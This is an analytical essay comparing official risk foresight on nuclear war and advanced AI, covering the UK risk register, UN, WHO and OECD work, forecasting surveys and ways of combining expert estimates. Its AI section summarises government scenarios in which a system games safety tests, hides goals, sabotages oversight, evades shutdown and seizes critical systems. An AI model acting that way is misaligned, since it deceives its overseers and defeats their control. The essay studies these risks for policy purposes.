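The UK government's 2023 risk register lists 89 risks. Five concern civil nuclear sites or radioactive material, such as an accident at a power station, and one covers attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Only "Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK" concerns a war between states that have nuclear weapons. The 2020 edition may not have included even that risk. Raine's summary of that edition for RUSI mentions only two nuclear dangers, an industrial accident and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.

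Miscalculation here means that one state launches a nuclear strike because it wrongly believes another is about to attack. In the reasonable worst case, two unnamed states fight a limited nuclear war. Casualties in the region are catastrophic, and famine follows because fallout and climate changes damage food production. Demand for imported food rises, so staple foods become much more expensive in Britain. Britain sends aid, helps its citizens in the region and prepares for more migrants.

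The scenario is sensible as far as it goes, and it rightly includes the effect on the climate. But it gives no number of weapons, death toll or estimate of how far harvests would fall, so a food company or local council could not use it to work out what to store. For the response, officials mention humanitarian assistance, border staff and staff who monitor radiation. They propose nothing to secure Britain's own food supply, although they expect the main effect at home to be on food prices.

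*Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, describes a wider set of consequences than the British scenario. Even a "limited" exchange could cause water and power systems to fail and economic shocks to spread far beyond the blast zone, when people most need working governments. The British scenario covers food prices, migration and some harm to businesses, but leaves out power, water and finance.

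It also excludes any war that draws Britain in. A separate entry describes a hostile state invading a member of NATO, the Western military alliance that includes Britain. The allies respond but fail to drive the invaders out, and the crisis continues. Officials do not mention nuclear weapons there. Yet the experts surveyed for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) thought a conflict between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of a nuclear catastrophe.

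### Why officials publish so little

Secrecy is the best-documented reason that foresight reports contain little about nuclear war. In a footnote to its 2023 National Risk Register, the UK government states that a separate scenario of a nuclear attack on the UK mainland or British interests overseas exists "at a higher classification". So the government has studied the danger, but outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly.

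Deterrence policy may also play a part. Deterrence depends on convincing an adversary that a state would use its nuclear weapons, so a government that relies on it may not want to publicise what their use would do. The main evidence for this is a November 2024 vote in which a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a new scientific study of the effects of nuclear war. In that vote, 144 countries were in favour and only Russia, France and the UK were against, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024). *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, adds that France and the UK reportedly lobbied other NATO members to vote no. Eight NATO members still voted in favour, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN.

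Deterrence cannot be the whole explanation, because the nuclear-armed states voted differently. China supported the study, while the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. The vote is also only indirect evidence about why the British government's own register is so brief, because the government would not control the study.

Governments may be reluctant to name adversaries, but that can't explain the missing numbers. Officials could, without offending anyone, describe a war in which two unnamed states each use 50 weapons. British officials write of "a hostile state" or "an adversary nation" when they describe an attack. They name Russia in the same document's entry on gas supplies, so the reluctance seems to apply to imagined wars.

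A fourth explanation is that nuclear war is the responsibility of defence ministries, while civilian officials write the registers. In Britain, each department identifies and assesses its own risks. Raine thought that some departments have more influence than others, which may push their risks up the list. A war between two distant states would involve the ministries for defence, foreign affairs, food and borders, and perhaps none of them would take the lead. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the published entry does not name the department responsible for it.

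Planners might also think there is nothing useful to write. In 1983 an expert committee convened by WHO concluded that health services could not prepare in any systematic way for a nuclear war, according to the UN yearbook. That is a reasonable view of an attack on Britain itself, but not of a war elsewhere, after which Britain would still have its hospitals, ports and farms and could have stored food in advance.

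### The scientific studies

WHO published reports on the health effects of nuclear war in 1983 and 1987, and another on nuclear weapons in 1993. The UN published its *Study on the Climatic and Other Global Effects of Nuclear War* in 1988. Both then stopped publishing such reports for about three decades. WHO's mandate to work on the subject lapsed in 2020. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which campaigns for abolition, describes this as a routine expiry in *We need to end nuclear weapons before they end us* (2025).

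The General Assembly adopted the resolution for a new UN study on 24 December 2024. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Secretary-General appointed 21 scientists, who serve in a personal capacity and cover seven fields, from radiation and climate to agriculture and economics. They are to examine the effects of a nuclear war at local, regional and planetary scale, from the first days to decades later. Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist, chairs the panel. It meets every three months and plans to finish its report by autumn 2027, according to The Japan Times. In April 2026 it consulted governments, scientists and campaigners at UN headquarters in New York, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026).

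The panel will need to show that it has an open mind. One of its deputy chairs, Tomonaga, a doctor from Nagasaki who survived the atomic bombing, told reporters he hoped to show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". That is close to the most extreme estimate in the field, and he said it before the panel had done its work. Governments that voted against the study could use the remark to dismiss the panel's findings.

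WHO's own update was harder to agree on. In an early WHO draft, the request to update the old reports was in square brackets, which mark unsettled text, and a progress report was due in 2027. The later draft removed the brackets but moved the date to 2029. Its twelve sponsors included the Marshall Islands and Kazakhstan, where the United States and the Soviet Union, respectively, tested nuclear weapons. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, passed the resolution in May 2025 by 86 votes to 14, with 28 abstentions, according to IPPNW's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025). Health Policy Watch's *WHO gets mandate to update its work on health impacts* quotes Chuck Johnson of IPPNW calling the European votes against it "very NATO-influenced", but he is a campaigner interpreting other people's motives.

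The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a study of the environmental effects of nuclear war in 2025. The United States had abstained in the vote on the UN study a few months earlier, but Americans were still interested in the science.

These studies matter to planners because most of the deaths might occur far from the explosions. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) announced a Stanford lecture by Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the Earth. Toon estimates that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout, and that failed harvests and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions. If the explosions killed 300 million people, these ratios would imply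 30 million deaths from fallout and three billion, or 90% of the total, from famine and breakdown.

Toon's estimate of famine deaths is also the least certain. To make it, scientists have to work through a chain of questions:

- which targets the two sides would hit, how much there is to burn in them, and whether it would catch fire
- how much smoke the fires would produce, what it would consist of, how high it would rise, and how much of it rain would wash out
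- how the climate would respond to the smoke that remained, and how crops would respond to the climate

Suppose the estimate of famine deaths were simply the product of these nine quantities, and each could be wrong by a factor of two. If every error went in the same direction, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 512 (2^9). If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be about a factor of eight (2^√9). Either way, the estimate needs a wide range around it.

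Campaigners seldom give the range of estimates. At a UN conference in December 2026, IPPNW (2026) said that more than 95% of Finland's population would lack adequate nutrition within two years of a war involving only a fraction of today's weapons. That figure depends on every estimate in the chain behind it. But if it is even roughly right, the British scenario of more expensive staple foods is far too mild for a reasonable worst case.

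### Estimating the likelihood

The UN panel's mandate covers the consequences of a nuclear war but not its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, made the largest attempt to estimate that probability, working with the Open Nuclear Network. Williams and colleagues recruited 41 superforecasters and 110 experts, who each had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. After interviewing senior specialists, they ran two surveys in 2024, one on the events that might lead to a catastrophe and one on policies to prevent it. The typical participant spent nine hours on the surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. Separately, 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

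The main question was how likely it is that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The last two columns of the table convert each median into a chance over five years, assuming constant risk over the 21 years, and into a score on the British register's scale of 1 to 5.

| Group | Median estimate by 2045 | Range of the middle half of answers | Chance over five years | British likelihood score |
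|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.24% | 2 |
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 1.2% | 3 |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% | 2.5% | 3 |

The experts' median is five times the superforecasters', but the two are only one step apart on the British scale. Shortening the horizon to two years, the period British officials use for malicious threats, would lower both scores by one step, because the experts' figure falls to about 0.5% and the superforecasters' to 0.1%.

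The table shows medians, which Williams and colleagues chose partly because extreme answers do not distort them. The experts' average would be higher than their median of 5%. A quarter of them answered 18.5% or more, a quarter between 5% and 18.5%, and a quarter between 1% and 5%, so the average must be at least about 6%, even if everyone in the lowest quarter answered zero.

Those who gave high estimates often pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave low ones stressed that nobody has used the weapons in war since 1945 and that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at cities. Williams and colleagues also asked everyone to guess the median expert's answer, because some research suggests that people who predict a group's view well also forecast events well. The third of experts whose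 guesses were least accurate gave the catastrophe a median probability of 25%, compared with 2% for the most accurate third. This is only weak evidence against the high estimates, because people tend to assume that others agree with them, so anyone with an unusual opinion will guess badly.

The survey was most informative about how one event might change the risk. Participants estimated the chance of an event, then the chance of a catastrophe with and without it. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of catastrophe by about 2.3. With a baseline risk of 5%, that means 11.5% if China invades. The two cases, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to 5%, so the risk without an invasion is (5 − 0.25 × 11.5) / 0.75, or about 2.8%. A third of the participants gave at least one answer that Williams and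 colleagues discarded because it was inconsistent with their other answers or their written reasons, although this affected fewer than 5% of all forecasts.

The median expert also thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by a quarter, and gave the network a 15% chance of being adopted. Cutting a 5% risk by a quarter lowers it by 1.25 percentage points, which would save at least 125,000 lives on average if the catastrophe kills at least 10 million people. On the superforecasters' figures, a 15% cut in a 1% risk would save at least 15,000. The true values could be far higher, because the survey did not separate a war that kills 10 million people from one that kills billions. For that reason, Williams and colleagues warned against using their results to calculate cost-effectiveness.

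The sample has gaps. Few participants came from eastern Europe or East Asia, the survey was only in English, and most of the experts worked in universities and think tanks. People in governments and armed forces were a minority, though they may know most about how leaders would behave.

Other forecasting work suggests that the numbers are less reliable than the medians make them look. For *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gathered 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters in three workshops. Each participant read about four fictional crises set in 2029, in which 25 people had already died, and estimated the chance of each further step of escalation: 100 more deaths, an adversary putting its nuclear forces on alert, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on an American state.

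Small disagreements about each step become huge by the last step. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance puts the chance of reaching the last one at 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% puts it at 1 in 10 billion. Estimates of all-out nuclear war in one crisis involving China differed by a factor of 10^20. Some of that spread means little, because nobody can tell 1 in 10 billion from 1 in a quadrillion. The researchers found no link between a person's field and their estimates, so the gap between experts and superforecasters in the larger survey may not appear in every exercise.

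The spread in estimates is a legitimate reason for officials not to publish a single probability, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing, because participants could disagree about the overall probability and still agree on where to act. Across all three workshops, their answers implied that in about 40–45% of cases where an adversary put nuclear forces on alert, it would do so before 100 more people had died. The researchers concluded that governments should pay more attention to preventing early alerts.

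### Neglected, or studied elsewhere?

Governments do estimate the chance of nuclear war, and the estimates affect their decisions. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom the Carnegie Endowment researchers cite, American intelligence agencies estimated in autumn 2022 that there was a 50% chance Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. President Biden reportedly spoke of "Armageddon", and American diplomats began a campaign to warn Moscow. The Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, later acknowledged that such fears were part of the reason America was reluctant to supply Ukraine with long-range weapons. Few pandemic scenarios have influenced decisions so directly. Foresight reports contain almost nothing about preventing a nuclear attack, mostly because that work goes on in secret.

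The evidence of neglect is stronger for what happens after the first nuclear explosion. When the Carnegie researchers asked participants for ways to stop a war from escalating further, many struggled and offered measures they would probably have proposed anyway. The UN's last broad study of the effects of nuclear war is from 1988. WHO lost its mandate without much notice and recovered it only after more than a year of campaigning, according to IPPNW's *When humanitarian impacts of nuclear weapons became a security issue* (2025). *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, followed a Stockholm workshop where researchers and policymakers discussed how such findings could inform policy.

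Secrecy doesn't justify this second gap. Food importers, hospitals and local councils would have to cope with a distant nuclear war, and they can't plan from a secret scenario, though one may help ministers and generals. Officials have already published an outline of such a war, and could add how many weapons are used, how far world harvests fall and when British shops would run short. From autumn 2027 they should be able to take the harvest figures from the UN panel that their government voted against.

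## Advanced AI in OECD and national scenarios

British officials keep their scenario of a nuclear attack secret, but they have published two sets of AI scenarios, the worst of which are frightening. The OECD has published summaries of the meetings where its experts argued over what to include. With these records, one can follow loss of control, the most extreme AI danger, from a first survey to finished scenarios.

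### From existential risks to AI futures

In March 2023, the OECD published notes on a closed workshop where its staff asked leading AI technologists what might be coming and what could go wrong (OECD, 2023). The workshop was part of an organisation-wide initiative called Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the collapse of society.

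In July 2023 the OECD announced the Expert Group on AI Futures, which studies benefits as well as risks. Its co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein of the German Chancellery. Within a year it had more than 65 members. The newer name is neutral about how bad the future could be, which may have made it easier for sceptics to take part.

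### What the survey did with loss of control

In August 2023 the OECD began surveying the group on 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. Members rated each from 0 to 10 for importance and for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded governments could do about it.

The OECD asked its expert members to combine the size of the effects and their probability in a single importance rating. An unlikely catastrophe has a better chance of ranking high under this rule than in the UN's survey, where a low likelihood rating lowers the score however severe the danger. An OECD expert who thought there was only a 1% chance that AI would escape human control, but considered it the gravest problem facing governments, could still rate its importance 10.

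An average can still hide disagreement. Suppose five of ten experts rate loss of control 10 and the other five rate it 0, while all ten rate online fraud 6. Fraud ranks higher, with an average of 6 against 5, although half the group thinks loss of control is the most important issue. The OECD therefore also calculated the variance of each item's ratings, which measures how far they spread around the average. In this example, the variance is 25 for loss of control and 0 for fraud. Staff planned to use high variance to find subjects worth debating.

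The actionability rating may have been a bigger obstacle. When the OECD's foresight staff turned early results into sketches of good and bad futures, they took the fifth of the items rated most important, about 26, and kept those also in the top half for actionability. This rule removes any danger that experts consider grave but think governments can do little about, even though it may need research most. The staff listed six undesirable futures, including frequent misuse, a race to the bottom on safety and harmful concentrations of power. None of the six was a loss of human control over AI. The closest was a lack of technical tools for safe and ethical AI.

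Members saw part of the problem and asked the OECD to explain that low actionability does not mean low priority. Staff later renamed the lowest category from "not worth it" to "not high priority". The meeting summary includes no scores for individual items, because answers were still coming in, so it doesn't show how the group rated loss of control.

By June 2024 the list had shrunk to 38 risks, and the OECD was drafting a report on the ten most important. It published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) that November. The abstract lists five of the ten priority risks: sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud that harm democracy, concentration of power, incidents in critical systems, and worsening inequality and poverty. Loss of control is not among those five. An uncontrolled system could cause an incident in a critical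 system, but so could a software bug. The policy priorities in the abstract are more relevant to loss of control, since they include AI "red lines" and investment in AI safety.

The OECD's wording is cautious in another 2024 report, where it wrote that some experts think humans could lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as machines with human-level or greater intelligence across a broad range of contexts. It immediately added that the plausibility of AGI is disputed and that many future risks do not require it. Both caveats are accurate, but "some experts" could mean three people or forty, so a minister can't tell whether the concern is marginal or common. The variance from the survey, or a simple count, would have been more informative.

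### The argument over human-level AI

AGI came up throughout the group's June 2024 meeting. Several members wanted a separate strand of work on it. They asked what governments should do if it arrived by 2027 or sooner, as some company leaders predicted, and how people could keep control of it. Others replied that doomsday and utopian talk already got too much attention, and that big technology companies encouraged it to raise money. One member wanted the group to start with the risks best supported by evidence.

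Another proposed studying "mediocre futures" instead of transformative superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In a mediocre future, a few AI abilities improve dramatically and the rest stay much the same. For example, language models might become far more capable but still invent facts.

This is a sensible way to study a single change, because a scenario that changes everything at once can't show which change caused which problem. As a way to choose what to prepare for, it has the same weakness as Britain's old entry on emerging diseases, which assessors based on the three outbreaks they had seen. Ranking risks by evidence also favours harms that have already happened, and a catastrophic loss of control of AI would provide that evidence too late.

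According to the OECD's summary, the co-chairs and staff suggested setting out both sides of the dispute over loss of control, so that policymakers could understand it. They also suggested reserving formal OECD publications for subjects on which members agree and using blog posts or working papers for exploratory ones. That lets contested ideas appear quickly, but the most extreme possibilities tend to appear in the documents with the least authority. The OECD can also say little about AI in weapons or nuclear command, because its remit excludes defence.

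### Four paths to 2030

In March 2025 the group planned scenarios for what the most advanced AI could do, ranging from a plateau to a transformation. Members questioned the target year of 2035, because AI might change greatly before 2030. Some wanted to include politics, economics and how widely people use AI, while others warned that the scenarios had to be narrow to be rigorous. They agreed to start with technical abilities and leave the rest for later. The OECD also planned to assess how likely each scenario was.

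*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026) describes four paths but gives no probabilities because of the uncertainty. It is an OECD working paper and carries a notice that it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members.

The most concrete part is a set of estimates based on measurements by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long each test task takes a human expert, then scores an AI system by the length of task it completes about half the time. Hobbs and colleagues projected this score to mid-2030 for each path.

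| Path | Historical comparison | Growth in task length | Software task in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 | Stops after one more doubling | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Moore's law for computer chips | Doubles about every seven months | 24 days |
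| Progress Accelerates | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

The figures match the growth rates only if a "day" means 24 hours of work. With a seven-month doubling time, about two hours in October 2025 becomes roughly 500 hours by mid-2030, which is 21 days of 24 hours but more than 60 working days. The difference between the paths is therefore larger than it appears in the table. A system on the third path could finish a software project that would take one person over three months.

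Hobbs and colleagues set out evidence for and against most of the paths. Rising costs could slow progress, because each generation of OpenAI's main models has used roughly a hundred times as much computing power as the one before. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and the five biggest-spending American companies were expected to invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. The researchers concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any path, and the experts they consulted agreed.

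Consensus worked differently here from the way the critics describe. People who disagreed about AGI could still agree that a wide range of futures was possible, so the extreme path stayed in. The drawback was that nobody had to say how likely that path was.

Two features of the method still play down the most extreme outcomes. Hobbs and colleagues rate AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale that stops at 5, the human level. A system far beyond human ability therefore gets the same score as one that equals people, the same flaw as the cap on Britain's impact scale. Superintelligence appears as one of two variants of the fastest path. The paths also cover only abilities, so the account of "Progress Accelerates" includes AI systems that pursue broad goals and revise them but does not discuss whether people could stop them.

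### How Britain's worst AI scenario changed

The UK Government Office for Science has written two sets of AI scenarios that consider what might happen to people. It wrote the first set, of five scenarios, in a hurry for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and published it in April 2025. It completed the second set in June 2026. Both sets run to 2030 and assume that the UK government takes no new action, so that officials can test policies against them.

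In the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the scenario with the most potential for catastrophe is "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge". A big company launches a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators suspect that it may behave well only because it recognises the tests. Some researchers fear that it could improve itself beyond anyone's control. Meanwhile, health care improves and some people work shorter weeks. The scenario ends before anyone finds out whether the fears are justified.

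The office put superintelligence itself on a separate list of wild cards, which it thought "possible, but not likely" by 2030. It added that their effects could be so large that policymakers might still want to consider them.

By 2026 the Government Office for Science had resolved the uncertainty in its worst scenario, "Take-Off". From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks. Automated AI research leads to rapid self-improvement, which the earlier scenarios included in their superintelligence wild card. During training, the leading system has developed hidden goals, including resisting human control. It sabotages work that might limit it, and its developers dismiss the warning signs because they are racing against China. By 2030 it controls critical systems. The office says that in the most extreme case this could threaten humanity's existence.

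| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI is useful even though progress slows |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Progress slows, but freely available models still cause serious harm |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Far more businesses use AI |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | A hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, takes its place |
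| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety score falls from 4 to 1 out of 5 |

The safety scores are the clearest evidence that the office changed its judgement. In 2023 it gave the scenario most likely to end in catastrophe a 4, close to the safest score, because the guardrails had held so far. In 2026 it gave the worst scenario the lowest possible score.

In "Open Frontier", a scenario where AI progress slows, operators also occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, avoid being shut down and coordinate many copies of themselves. This usefully corrects the view, common in the OECD debate, that loss of control matters only if AGI arrives.

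The office became vaguer about biological weapons, however. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", intelligence services learn that terrorist groups are using open AI models to develop bioweapons, and a successful attack seems only a matter of time. In the 2026 scenarios, malicious people might exploit AI's "dual-use scientific capabilities". Readers have to look in the glossary to learn that this can include biological weapons. Officials may have wanted to avoid advertising a method or alarming the public, but the new wording is less useful to health planners.

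Neither set of scenarios contains a catastrophe that planners could rehearse. "Take-Off" ends with a dangerous system in control. The damage it might do appears only in an outlook to 2040, which lists possibilities including cyberattacks, disrupted infrastructure and the persuasion of powerful people. The scenario has no date, sequence of events or number of casualties, whereas Britain's pandemic entry, despite its faults, includes the number of patients a hospital should expect.

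### What the evidence of 2026 rules out

The OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario was out of date for software work almost as soon as it appeared. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and published four months later. By then, according to the Government Office for Science, METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete had reached about 12 hours, three times the level at which AI remains until 2030 in the scenario.

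The comparison with the other paths is more surprising. In the table, each path starts at two hours in October 2025 and takes seven months to double for the first time. The table shows where each path should be now and when it should reach 12 hours.

| Path | Task length in December 2026 | Date it reaches 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4 hours | Never |
| Progress Slows | About 7 hours | September 2027 |
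| Progress Continues | 8 hours | April 2027 |
| Progress Accelerates | About 9 hours | March 2027 |
| METR's measurement | – | February 2026 |

AI could complete 12-hour tasks about a year earlier than in the fastest path, probably because that path uses a seven-month doubling time from older data. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of tasks AI can complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This 180-fold increase in 23 months is equivalent to doubling about every three months. Doubling every seven months would have produced a length of about 39 minutes by February 2026. The office still cites the seven-month rate in an annex to the same document.

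If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every three months, it will reach the mid-2030 mark for "Progress Continues" in the summer of 2027. Even at the old, slower rate, it would reach that mark in 2029. In February 2026 it was two doublings away from the 48-hour mark for "Progress Slows".

Software is an unusually favourable case for AI, because a computer can check whether a program works and the system can train on the result. The Government Office for Science warns that METR's measure captures partial reliability on one kind of task and does not show that AI can work as independently on others. The slower paths are more believable for physical work, where Hobbs and colleagues estimated that AI in 2025 could manage simulated robot tasks of only a minute or two.

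In "Slow Burn", the slowest British scenario, AI in 2030 outperforms experts in software and other work that a computer can check, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended tasks.

AI progress in software can no longer stall at its 2025 level. It could still stop if money, chips or electricity ran short, but at a much higher level than the OECD described. The trend could still slow as "Progress Slows" describes, though that scenario's figure for software in 2030 already looks too low. "Progress Continues" and "Progress Accelerates" are both still possible, and their predicted task lengths for December 2026 differ by less than an hour, too little to tell them apart.

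The British scenarios have aged better because their minimum level of AI capability is higher. Even the lowest capability score in the 2026 set means AI substantially better than that year's systems. All five futures are still possible in broad outline.

### How much weight the extreme futures get

Readers shown four paths side by side may treat them as equally likely, even if told not to. For AI capabilities, this gives too little weight to faster progress. If, to use invented figures, the true chances of the four paths from slowest to fastest are 0%, 20%, 40% and 40%, a reader who gives each 25% puts the chance of one of the two faster paths at 50% instead of 80%. Including a plateau that AI had already passed also shifts the middle of the range towards slower progress, and officials looking for a moderate assumption will tend to choose something near the middle.

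The same layout may have the opposite effect for loss of control. AI systems escape human control in two of Britain's five scenarios, and in one of those they take over critical systems. Officials who gave each scenario a 20% chance would rate the "Take-Off" outcome by 2030 as more likely than many forecasters would accept. Giving a possible disaster extra attention is reasonable when preparation is cheap, but officials should know that they are doing so, and those deciding how much to spend need at least a rough range of probabilities.

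How officials use a scenario can matter more than how many pages it gets. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows, leaving "Take-Off" as one of three instead of one of five. It also extended all three further into the future to test health and care services under more extreme conditions. On the face of it, these changes gave the extreme scenario more weight.

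The department also changed the scenarios' "security" question. The Government Office for Science had asked whether AI would stay controllable, act as intended and resist misuse by malicious people. The department asked instead whether governance could manage risk "without constraining competitiveness". A planner could answer that question fully without considering how a hospital would keep treating patients if it had to switch off its AI systems. The question is still reasonable for a ministry that wants hospitals to adopt AI, and the department did set out to find points of failure.

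## Whether expert groups misjudge rare events

Officials who want even a rough probability for a scenario such as "Take-Off" have to ask people for it, usually a group. The critics expect the group's answer to be too low for a rare disaster, while Sunstein's work suggests it could be too high. Researchers have no real global catastrophes to test these estimates against, but they have watched panels change their minds, compared rules for combining answers, and scored the short-term forecasts of people who also forecast catastrophes. They have found errors in both directions, depending largely on how organisers ask the question and combine the answers.

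### What convergence in a Delphi panel means

In most early Delphi exercises, the answers converged from round to round. In a few, they split into two groups around different values, so the median described at most one group.

A narrower spread of answers shows that panellists changed their answers, but not that they agree or are right. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, defines consensus as a satisfactory reduction in the spread of answers and warns organisers that extreme values can distort the final forecast. This is good advice for sales forecasts, but when a panel is assessing a rare catastrophe, the extreme answer may come from the only panellist with relevant knowledge.

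Some definitions of consensus ignore a lone dissenter. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked how vulnerable different groups are to each risk. They counted the experts as agreeing if 90% of the ratings fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale. By that rule, ten people have reached consensus when nine choose 1 and the tenth chooses 5.

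Feedback improves a panel's estimate when the least informed members change their answers the most. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1%. Four well-informed panellists say 1% and six others say 0.1%, so the median is 0.1%. If two of the six read the reasons and switch to 1%, the median becomes 1%, which is correct, although four people still disagree. If the organisers instead circulate only the median and the four well-informed panellists adopt it, all ten will agree on 0.1%, a tenth of the true chance.

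In the experiment that Goodwin and Wright described, people who saw reasons changed their answers less often but usually for the better, which suggests that circulating reasons helps. The wider evidence is thin. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, noted that there were few validation studies and that these often left out relevant conditions. Without those details, a reader can't tell which kind of convergence took place. The Delphi method has still remained popular. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024.

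### Combining ten answers

After the last round, someone has to combine the answers into one number. In the example of the engineered virus that could kill five million people, nine experts might put the chance at 0.1% while the tenth now says 20%. The geometric mean of odds is a compromise between the median and the ordinary mean. It is calculated by converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the ten odds together, taking the tenth root and converting the result back to a probability.

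| Rule | Combined probability | Expected deaths | British likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 5,000 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.17% | 8,700 | 1 |
| Mean | 2.1% | 104,500 | 3 |

For the same set of expert answers, the mean implies about twenty times as many deaths as the median. Neither is right in every case, because the right rule for combining answers depends on where the experts' numbers came from. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the conditions under which common rules produce the correct probability.

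The mean is correct if exactly one expert has the right picture of the world and all ten are equally likely to be that expert. The geometric mean suits experts who all repeat the same evidence. If each expert has separate evidence, the organiser should start from the odds they all held beforehand and multiply them by the factor by which each expert's odds have changed.

That last rule can give very different answers for the same ten estimates. Suppose nine experts say 0.1% and one says 20%. If everyone started at 0.1% and only the tenth expert found any evidence, the correct answer is 20%. But if everyone started at 1% and each of the nine found a separate, independent reason to lower their estimate, their combined evidence outweighs the tenth expert's, and the correct answer is about 1 in 4 billion. An organiser who collects only the numbers can't tell these situations apart.

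Even when experts agree, the right group forecast can depend on whether they have the same evidence. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), two people forecast whether a coin of unknown bias will land heads. Each has seen one flip come up heads and puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. That is the right forecast if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice and the right forecast is 3/4.

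Forecasters therefore often "extremize" an average, pushing it away from 50% and towards 0% or 100%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) includes a proof, for one statistical model, that a small push is more likely to help than to hurt. But according to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), simply moving the average closer to 0% or 100% improves it only if the event has an underlying probability of 50%, which excludes rare events.

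The error can be very large. Suppose two experts both start from 0.1% and independent evidence raises each of them to 2%. Multiplying their odds as if they had started from 50% gives a combined probability of 0.04%, which is lower than their original estimate. Accounting for the true starting point gives 29%. A standard correction that improves ordinary forecasts could therefore erase a well-founded warning about a catastrophe, and on this point the critics have a strong case.

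### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest experiment on how groups judge global catastrophes was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute, which later ran the nuclear survey, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and to answer dozens of shorter-term questions.

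Participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons with a team. According to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, they could win prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. No one can pay people for accuracy about 2100, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned more for coming close. This is a kind of consensus method, because it rewards knowledge of the group's opinion, which may not be close to the truth.

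The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table shows the median estimates for 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
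| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

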